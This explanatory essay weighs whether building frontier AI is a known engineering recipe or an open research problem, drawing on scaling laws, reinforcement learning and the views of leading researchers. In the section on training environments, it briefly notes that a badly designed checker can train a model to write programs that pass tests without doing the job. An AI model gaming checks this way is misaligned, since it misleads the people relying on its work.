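# Whether frontier AI is a known engineering target or an open research problem

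## What separates an engineering target from a research problem

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. These systems can write, code, analyse images and work through scientific problems, whereas earlier systems each did one narrow job. A government that wants to lead in frontier AI can launch a national project, concentrating money, chips, energy and people on building such systems. Whether that is a sensible use of public money depends on whether the task is an engineering target or an open research problem. It is an engineering target if applying a known method at greater scale will produce the most capable systems, and officials can then plan the project much as they would plan a railway. If those systems instead depend on ideas that nobody has yet had, the task is an open research problem, and officials cannot set a date for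 success however much they spend.

### How developers build frontier AI

Today's frontier systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result, and every connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithm adjusts them each time the network makes a mistake. A network that sorts pictures may develop early layers that respond to edges and later layers that respond to faces, though nobody specified either.

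Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They also use the word for the chips that do the calculations.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, such as the next word in a document. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from people who prefer one answer to another or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check on whether the answer is right.

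The dispute is over whether it is enough to pre-train a large neural network and then apply reinforcement learning, with more compute and data at each round. Supporters of this recipe lean on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. But the recipe has changed. Earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs. Since January 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' account, they have come increasingly from the later training stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Researchers call improvements in method "algorithmic progress" when they give more performance for the same compute, or the same performance for less. Because the method keeps changing in this way, it is harder to call "known" than the word "recipe" suggests.

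### Why the distinction matters to states

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, makes the claim that gives the question its political weight. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that centralized bureaucracies do well at exploiting existing technology, and so at catching up, while decentralized systems do better at pioneering. He cites economies that grew fast by catching up and stalled when the technology changed. Moscow officials ran Zelenograd, the Soviet answer to Silicon Valley, from the centre, and the Soviet Union missed the computer revolution although it had the scientists. Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, yet about two thirds of Japanese research spending went into better processes, and the country's tightly linked firms were slow to move into software. Western Europe grew by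 absorbing American mass production until the 1970s, when it had used up the backlog of techniques to adopt. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Frey argues that planners can manage standard operations, but when the technology is uncertain they lack the local knowledge and benchmarks to tell good work from bad.

This generalization describes whole economies over decades and applies only loosely to a single project. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, looks like an exception, but whether it is depends on how much physicists knew before it began. Frey's AI example is also dated. He noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning. Later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, scored far higher on the first version of the test. Large companies produced that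 gain, but they did so as reinforcement learning and longer calculation were joining model size as sources of progress, so the gain weakens Frey's example more than his general claim.

China is a harder case for Frey. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) cites China's position in electric vehicles, telecommunications, quantum communication and cheap, capable AI models against the old belief that authoritarian states can mobilize capital for early growth but cannot innovate. It attributes this to Beijing's combination of firm political control with a thriving private sector, well-regarded universities and scientists who were free to join research networks abroad. Frey cites the Chinese start-up DeepSeek as an example of the firms without strong political connections that prove most innovative. The two accounts disagree about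 China's prospects, but in both, invention happened where the state had left room for it. They therefore offer little support for expecting invention from a project that pulled the whole field under one plan.

If Frey is broadly right, a known target favours mobilization, because a state that can direct chips, electricity and engineers to one purpose gains by doing so. Mobilization is a disadvantage when the problem is open, because the state commits resources to one route before anyone knows where it leads, and people with other ideas may find no one else to fund them. Automated research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers, might remove this disadvantage. Decentralized systems rely on many people making independent attempts, and if compute could supply those attempts instead, a central planner could buy them. Frey rejects this idea because he expects language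 models to fall back on the consensus in their training data, and he does not think AI will soon make human exploration obsolete.

### Five tests, tried on a bridge and a disease

An engineering target is a goal that people know is possible and know how to reach, and whose remaining work they can divide, schedule and measure. An open research problem is a goal that requires at least one idea nobody has found yet, so nobody can fix a completion date by adding resources. Five tests distinguish the two, and nearly all of them give different results for a long bridge and a cure for a disease of unknown cause.

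| Test | A long bridge | A cure for an unexplained disease |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specified end state? | Yes: site, length, load and lifetime | Roughly: patients recover and stay well |
| Is there proof that it is possible? | Yes: comparable bridges stand elsewhere | No, unless some patients have already recovered |
| Is the route known? | Yes: survey, foundations, towers, deck | No: nobody knows what causes the illness |
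| Can anyone measure partial progress? | Yes: in metres of finished deck | Poorly: a drug may improve a blood test and help no one |
| Can managers divide and schedule the work? | Yes: contractors work in parallel to a calendar | They can schedule experiments but not the discovery |

Extra funding affects engineering targets and research problems differently. Adding a second crew to a bridge project brings the opening day forward, at least until the crews get in each other's way. Adding a second laboratory to work on a disease raises the chance of a discovery in any given year, and ten more may raise it further, but the date of the discovery remains uncertain. Spending on a research problem need not be wasted, because it pays for more attempts. Much of the argument about automated research is over whether AI could make attempts so plentiful that this difference would stop mattering in practice.

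A problem can change from one kind to the other over time. Curing a disease becomes an engineering target if a researcher traces the disease to a bacterium that an existing antibiotic kills, because only manufacture and distribution remain. Building a bridge can become a research problem if the bridge is longer than any before it, because it may move in the wind in ways that the usual formulas do not cover.

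The test of the route matters most, because one missing idea can stall a project that passes every other test. The test of measurement is the easiest to misread. A steadily rising score shows that a project is improving on that measure, but people readily take it as a sign that the project is getting closer to its goal, which it may not be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the forecasting literature for the research organization RAND, finds a similar distinction at the centre of the expert dispute about AI. Language models largely drafted the report, and its human authors checked it. It separates the question of whether scaling will keep delivering gains from the question of whether such gains are sufficient for general intelligence. A smooth scaling law is evidence on the first question but much weaker evidence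 on the second.

### Three targets

Matching today's frontier means building a system as capable as the best that now exist. The goal is specified, and systems already on sale to the public show that it can be reached. A follower also has help that a pioneer lacks. It can use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. It can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it can spread advanced capabilities but cannot directly extend them. The method is less certain than the goal's feasibility, because companies disclose little about how they train their most advanced models. The frontier also moves, so a follower that matches the best system from the year it started may still be behind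 when it finishes.

The next target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This specification is looser than a bridge's, and definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar lower, at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Differences in wording can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap reflects the time employers would need to adopt the machines, but the survey's results also changed with how the question was framed.

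Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and power would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The term is defined by consequences rather than abilities, as AGI is, so a laboratory could have an AGI for some time before it noticeably affected the economy. A state that wants military or economic power from AI therefore has to deploy the technology as well as develop it.

The human brain is a proof of possibility because it shows that general intelligence can exist in a physical object, but it does not show that the recipe can produce it. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, write that many of the largest AI organizations treat AGI as a concrete target for the next decade. In the same report, they consider it unclear whether today's methods are enough to reach it, or can be extended until they are. A company can set a target date without knowing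 how to meet it, so corporate roadmaps are weak evidence on the third test.

Going beyond AGI is the least specified of the targets. Genewein and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They see four possible pathways to it:

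- further scaling of models, data and compute
- new paradigms, meaning sharp departures from the current method
- large collectives of AI agents
- recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more

Only scaling has a historical record to extrapolate from. Theory does provide an endpoint, an idealized agent called AIXI that would do best on average across all tasks a computer could pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. But AIXI is incomputable, so no machine can run it and real systems can only approximate it. Tracking general intelligence above the human level with any finite set of tests is also an unsolved problem, according to Genewein and colleagues.

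### Three positions

One position holds that scaling compute, data and reinforcement learning is a recipe that a mobilizing state can follow. Another holds that transformative AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs, such as ways for a machine to learn from as little experience as a human needs, handle situations unlike its training data, and take in new knowledge without losing the old. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists all three among the open problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve. A third position holds that AI systems that do research will make invention a matter of adding compute.

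These positions overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. Someone can consistently hold the first about matching today's frontier and the second about AGI. The third requires much of the first to be true, because the recipe would have to produce a system that can do original research before anyone could buy ideas from it.

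## The view that the recipe is known

People who believe that a state could build the most capable AI by scaling up a known method start from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation had beaten, by a wide margin, methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the US military research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision likewise replaced hand-designed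 features with neural networks that learn their own.

Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short run and satisfies them. In his account, progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning on a larger scale. This pattern appeals to planners because they can buy computation more reliably than insight.

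The essay supports a narrower claim than readers often take from it. Sutton advises researchers to back methods that keep improving as computation grows, but this does not imply that text prediction is the last such method anyone will need. Search and learning are families of methods, and researchers had to find the versions that worked, such as hidden Markov models (a statistical technique) for speech and self-play for Go. Sutton also wants systems that can make discoveries themselves rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered, and pre-training on human writing supplies many of those existing discoveries.

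### What the scaling laws predict

Scaling laws gave this history a form that engineers could budget with. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found a power law linking a language model's size to its performance, meaning that each multiplication of the size by a given factor cuts the avoidable error by a fixed proportion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

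L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by its limited training data. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

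Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute can split the increase evenly by multiplying both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The size penalty then falls to 68 percent of its old value (3.2^−0.34), and the data penalty to 72 percent (3.2^−0.28). The table applies this to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

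| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| E, unavoidable | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^a, limited size | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| B/D^b, limited data | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.86 |

Ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss but only about 4 percent of the total. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 14.4 to 15.5 percent, and a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5. The next tenfold increase would again remove about 30 percent of the remaining avoidable loss, which would be a smaller absolute gain for ten times the compute. Even so, a planner can estimate the result quantitatively before training the model, which is rare in research.

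DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test such an estimate. The 2022 analysis implied that the company's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was four times too large for its training compute. Chinchilla used the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher.

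The same result exposed a mistake in the recipe. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data, and most large models of the next two years followed that pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs instead of from finished ones. The error wasted compute, but believers in the recipe can fairly call it an engineering fault because more careful experiments corrected it without a new concept.

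The constants have also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They obtained exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and a floor of 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper added to the error. The 2022 constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20, and the new fit implies about 20. The new fit also leaves less room for improvement, because it puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.16 above the floor, rather than 0.25.

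The re-fit does make the formula more useful for planning in one respect, because a developer can keep roughly the same ratio of data to parameters when scaling up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the best ratio changes with compute raised to the power (a − b)/(a + b). The re-fitted exponents a and b are nearly equal, so that power is close to zero, and even a thousandfold increase in compute would shift the ratio by less than a fifth.

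It is less clear how well the formula predicts runs much larger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used it to predict the loss of larger runs from smaller ones and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. That paper promotes a rival formula, but Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed that their curve bent at larger scales and left the matter for later work. This weakness matters most when the planned run is far larger than the tests, as it would be in a national project.

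### Counting orders of magnitude

The best-known forecast built on these regularities is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher. He measured the drivers of progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Physical compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year, and better algorithms contributed a similar amount. He multiplied the two into what he called effective compute and compared its growth in the four years before GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with its growth in the four years after.

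| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times |
| Effective compute | 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times, best guess 100,000 |

Aschenbrenner called a further driver "unhobbling". It covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it work through a problem in steps, run software tools and process more text at once. These changes do not fit on this scale. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027, producing models able to do the work of an AI researcher. He called this "strikingly plausible", with large error bars.

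The argument allows that new ideas may be needed. Aschenbrenner accepts that individual discoveries look random but points out that their combined effect has been regular. In image recognition, algorithms became about three times more efficient each year from 2012 to 2021. If that continues, a planner can count on further gains without knowing which ideas will produce them, much as a chip buyer plans for falling prices. This is the view's best answer to the objection that research cannot be scheduled. The answer depends on whether the improvements still needed resemble those that produced the trend, or whether one of them is of a different kind and the rest are no use without it.

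Aschenbrenner himself identified a candidate for such an idea. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, contained about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can repeat data, but he cited research in which the benefit fell rapidly to nothing after about 16 passes. He compared the solution to AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then surpassed people by playing millions of games against itself. He called finding an equivalent of self-play for language models "a key research problem" and saw a real chance that progress would stall without it. So in 2024, even the leading case for a known route to AGI included a step that nobody had publicly demonstrated.

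He also gave a reason to hurry that applies to states. Spending on a single computing cluster cannot keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and chips can be specialized for AI only once. He therefore expected effective compute to grow far more this decade than in the decades after it. He thought that if the scale-up did not reach AGI by the early 2030s, further progress toward it could be slow.

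### What laboratory leaders have claimed

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further than Aschenbrenner's trend lines, writing in *Reflections* that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). According to Time, OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Altman did not describe the method, so outsiders could not check the claim, and he had a commercial interest in making it. In the same post he expected further "twists and turns" in AI development. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already reached AGI, he told enthusiasts to lower their expectations.

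Altman was more specific about the resources required in *Three Observations*, from February 2025, where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, going from 10 units of resources to 100 adds as much intelligence as going from 100 to 1,000, and steady progress requires resources that keep multiplying. Altman gave no unit for intelligence, which makes the relationship hard to test, but it implies that models can keep improving as long as someone can pay for the resources.

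Genewein and colleagues, who include the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, give a more recent and more guarded account from inside a laboratory. They estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, which they get by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and rounding down. Aschenbrenner's estimate two years earlier was close to this, though the two share some underlying data. Genewein and colleagues think training on data that AI systems generate for themselves, through reinforcement learning and work as agents, may overcome the shortage of text "relatively smoothly". But they consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. The growth in resources is well documented, but they are much less sure what capabilities those resources will produce.

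### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Since 2024, the case for a known recipe has come to depend on reinforcement learning, because it can use more compute to improve models without a matching supply of new human text. It is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program against a set of tests.

1. Attempt: the model writes many different programs for the same task. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
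2. Score: a checker runs the tests and gives each program a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails.
3. Update: the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely and those made in failed attempts less likely.

The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model, and developers add harder tasks as it improves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described this progression in *Will scaling work?* (2023), before companies had released reasoning models. His essay is a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer imagines a model that succeeds in one of 100 attempts, then in ten, then in 90, and then moves on to longer programs.

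Reinforcement learning needs some successes to work with. A model that solves a task once in 100 tries will produce about ten successes in 1,000 attempts, which the algorithm can reinforce. If the model succeeds once in a million tries, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all score zero and provide nothing to distinguish good choices from bad. This is why the recipe starts with pre-training, which gets the model to succeed sometimes, and then uses reinforcement learning to make success common.

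Patel's Skeptic objected that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning improves a model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out abilities it already had. Later reasoning models have weakened this objection as a prediction about performance. Reinforcement learning may still have a limit, though, because a method that only makes rare successes common could eventually run out of rare successes.

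Developers also need to know how the gains grow with compute, but the 2022 formula covers only pre-training. Much of the early evidence concerned the first gains, which took the least compute. Aschenbrenner cites OpenAI's InstructGPT, in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger without that training. He also cites agent tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. GPT-4 solved 5 percent of these tasks as a base model, 20 percent with the later training it had at release, and nearly 40 percent with better training and tools. Several changes contributed to the last figure, so it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Early gains of this size also do not show how much a hundredfold increase in compute would add.

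To estimate the benefit of letting a model compute for longer when it answers, he relies on a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex. In that experiment, using about 16 times more compute during play improved results as much as using ten times more in training. He reasoned that if language models behaved similarly, letting them think 10,000 times longer might help as much as about 1,000 times more pre-training. Because Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, the comparison with language models is only suggestive.

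The philosopher Toby Ord objects that reinforcement learning yields little for each unit of compute. In pre-training, a model gets a correction from every token in a document, but in the programming example it may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. The amount of information per token is even lower for longer tasks, which would matter most for automating skilled work.

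The Believer's view that most web text is irrelevant to the work people want from AI suggests a reply. A pass or fail measures success at that work directly, so one bit about whether a proof is correct may be more useful than thousands of bits about a shop's product pages. How far this makes up for the smaller number of bits is an empirical question, and the answer affects the recipe's cost more than whether it works in principle. If Ord is right, the recipe could keep working but become too expensive to follow, and a state would then need a more efficient method, which would be a new idea.

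### From errors on text to abilities

The argument is weakest where it moves from the scaling law to the conclusion people draw from it. The formula predicts how well a model will guess the next token, but states want systems that can design weapons, run laboratories or write software. The formula can't be used to predict whether a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 will produce any of these abilities. Patel's Skeptic adds that language models already beat people at next-token prediction, so getting better at it need not bring them closer to human abilities in general.

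Believers reply that a model must have absorbed some biology to predict the next paragraph of a biology book well. Training on computer code also seems to improve reasoning in ordinary language. Aschenbrenner notes that OpenAI found a consistent trend in GPT-4's coding performance across a millionfold range of compute, and that other abilities show similar trends on a suitable scale. The choice of scale calls for some caution, because a researcher who tries several measures after seeing the results is likely to find one that produces a straight line.

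Predictions of ability from loss can be badly wrong, and one old estimate was far too pessimistic. Patel's Skeptic extrapolated from scaling curves that an AI reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP of training and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. By 2026 Genewein and colleagues could cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system had generated, many with proofs that a computer can check. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year after GPT-4, in line with the trend Genewein and colleagues report, they still used less than a ten-millionth of the compute in the Skeptic's estimate. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so these manuscripts do not settle whether the estimate was wrong for other sciences. But they suggest that loss on text is a poor guide to when any particular ability will arrive, and that predictions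 based on it can be too early or too late.

Sarma and colleagues reach a compatible judgement about forecasting as a whole. They accept that scaling laws have shown regularity but find that the influential models built on compute trends lack independent validation. Although this hardly matters for matching today's frontier, it is a serious problem for AGI, because no one has yet observed the level of loss, or the amount of reinforcement learning, at which a model can do nearly all cognitive work.

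### What a state would have to assemble

If the recipe is known, a national project is largely a matter of procurement. *The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, that the leading laboratories will effectively merge, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. With so small a team, people are a modest share of the cost on this view, and most of the effort goes into construction.

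The amount of hardware required keeps rising. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of data on the industry, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held and a state took three years to build a centre equal to today's largest, the record would be about 35 times larger by the time it opened.

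If the state relied on pre-training alone, it would run short of data before it ran short of chips. One method in the 2022 study gives 26.5 trillion tokens as the right amount of training data for a trillion-parameter model, close to the roughly 30 trillion in the de-duplicated Common Crawl. A model ten times larger would need 292 trillion. The state might add government archives or licensed material, but these would be unlikely to supply the missing 260 trillion or so. The plan therefore depends on synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the newest parts of the recipe.

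Reinforcement learning requires training environments, which are collections of tasks with simulated workplaces and reliable checkers. Engineers can produce these in quantity for programming and mathematics. This is harder for tasks such as planning a military campaign or running a biology experiment, because the result may take months to appear or experts may disagree about whether it was good. The algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, so a poorly designed checker trains the model in the wrong behavior, such as writing programs that pass the tests without doing the job.

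Engineers may be the hardest input to buy, despite their small number. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories' approaches to diverge because they keep their key methods secret. The recipe may therefore be known to a few hundred people in a handful of companies. A government that can recruit or compel them starts with an engineering plan. Otherwise, it must rediscover much of what they know, though published papers and open-weight models would help.

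## The view that unknown breakthroughs are still needed

Others argue that even a government that recruited all of those engineers would not know how to build AGI, because the engineers do not know either. People who hold this view mostly accept that the recipe can match today's frontier. They doubt that it is enough to reach AGI or go beyond it, and they disagree about what is missing.

### Sutskever on scaling and generalization

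Ilya Sutskever is an awkward critic for believers in the recipe because he helped create it. He co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist, and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. Companies had loved scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk investment, unlike research. But the supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

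Sutskever's evidence is the uneven ability of current models. A model that does well on hard tests may introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second. He suspects this is partly due to the choice of training tasks. Pre-training used all the text available, but developers have to pick the tasks for reinforcement learning, and they tend to pick them with public tests in mind. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who also does well but practised for only 100 hours.

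Sutskever thinks widening the practice to cover judgement and taste as well as competitions would miss the underlying fault, which is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain this, since sight and movement mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution is much less likely to have prepared them for those. He infers that humans have a better way of learning, and that machines could have one too.

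The inference is plausible but not conclusive. Sutskever conceded that neurons may do more computation than people think. If they do, part of the human advantage could come from compute, which a state can buy, rather than from an undiscovered principle.

Sutskever also distinguishes ideas that save effort from ideas that are necessary. A value function estimates partway through a task how well it is going, so a model can learn before it gets its final score, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says that anything they achieve can be done without them, only more slowly. They would count as ordinary algorithmic progress, which Aschenbrenner's trend lines already include. He thinks better generalization is different, and that "a lot hinges" on understanding it.

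Sutskever said in the interview that a system might learn as well as a human in 5 to 20 years. Three days later, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports. This makes his position harder to test than the headlines suggested. Rising scores do not count against it, and only a system built by the existing method that learned as people do would clearly refute it.

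Sutskever will not describe his ideas, so outsiders cannot check his claim any better than they could check Altman's, and he too has raised billions of dollars on the strength of it. For planners, it still matters that even SSI, a company founded on the need for new ideas, wants a large computer once it thinks it has such an idea. In July 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), Sutskever announced that SSI had research worth scaling up and a deal with the chip maker Nvidia that should raise its computing capacity about tenfold.

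### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for years and left in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, goes further. When Gamble asked him in *AI for the Real World* whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence, he said "Absolutely no", though he agreed that they are useful and have a market. Gamble works for an investor in AMI Labs. LeCun also called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS" in a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April.

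He wants machines to have a world model, meaning a learned model that predicts what the world will be like after a given action. Such a model makes planning possible:

1. The system forms a description of the present situation.
2. It considers an action and predicts the situation that would follow, then repeats this for further actions.
3. It compares the predicted outcomes with its goal and carries out the most promising sequence.

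LeCun thinks learning such a model takes video, audio, scientific measurements and other noisy data, which developers of language models tend to neglect. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that language models have succeeded "because language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). Machines can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that drives itself everywhere.

The lack of such robots is weaker evidence for a missing breakthrough than it seems, because motors, batteries, safety rules and the cost of rare accidents also hold robots back, and a better learning method would not remove all of these. If AGI means matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a system could qualify and still be unable to load a dishwasher. Under that definition, LeCun's claim applies to AGI only if planning in general, including planning a research programme or a negotiation,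 depends on the kind of prediction that language models lack.

### Four critics who make different claims

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles while at Google, argued in 2024 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that language models mainly reapply stored patterns. He also complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for other research. But when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC that December, he accepted that it could adapt to new tasks as earlier models could not, though he denied that it was AGI. In 2025 he cut his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five.

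Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has changed his view the least. He argued in 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI and that the field needed new architectures (the basic designs of neural networks). He repeated this around March 2026 in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The absence of AGI so far is consistent with his claim, but also with the claim that scaling needs a few more years. He counts Meta's delay of a model and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right" as signs that insiders are losing faith, but both could as easily reflect poor management.

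In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. He said that without a goal in the world, a model has nothing to correct itself against as it goes along. He still favours methods that use more compute, as he did in *The Bitter Lesson*, but he doubts that imitating human text is one of the methods that will last.

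Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, only partly shares this view. In October 2025 he estimated that AI agents would need about a decade to work like real employees, citing their inability to keep learning among other faults. But he called these problems difficult and surmountable, which describes a long engineering programme with some research in it. In January 2026 he wrote that the share of his code produced by agents had risen within weeks from about a fifth to about four fifths. He was writing about coding and did not withdraw his earlier forecast.

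### What is supposed to be missing

The complaints are about four capabilities. Critics often conflate the claim that current systems lack a capability with the claim that acquiring it will take an idea nobody has had.

**Continual learning** is the ability to keep learning after training ends. A new bookkeeper finds out in her first week that one client always sends invoices in the wrong currency, and within months she handles many such quirks without thinking. A language model's weights, by contrast, stay the same while it works. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* explains that a model holds new documents and instructions in a separate window of text, which disappears when the conversation ends. Developers can have the model keep notes and reread them, but practised skill is harder to write down than facts. Further training is also difficult, because adjusting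 the weights to new material can overwrite what the model knew before, a fault called catastrophic forgetting.

A model with fixed weights and good notes would refute both claims if it improved as fast as a new employee over several months in an unfamiliar job. A model that did so through a new way of updating its weights would also close the gap, but the critics could rightly say that this was the missing idea. In August 2026, Globes relayed unconfirmed reports that SSI has a model whose weights change as it reads. If the reports are true, one research problem may already be turning into an engineering target, though only at one company.

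**Learning from few examples** is the point of Sutskever's driving lesson. A cleaner test would give a person and a model the same rulebook for an invented board game and a dozen practice games, then compare how well they play. Models already pick up new patterns from a handful of examples in a prompt, so the dispute is over how much a new task can differ from anything in their training. A decisive test would remove a whole field, such as programming, from the pre-training data and then teach it to the model with one textbook and a few hundred exercises. If the model reached the standard of a good student, the claim would fail. The comparison would be fair because the rest of the model's pre-training would correspond to what the student had learned earlier in life. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for this experiment, because it requires training a large model from scratch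 with a whole field left out.

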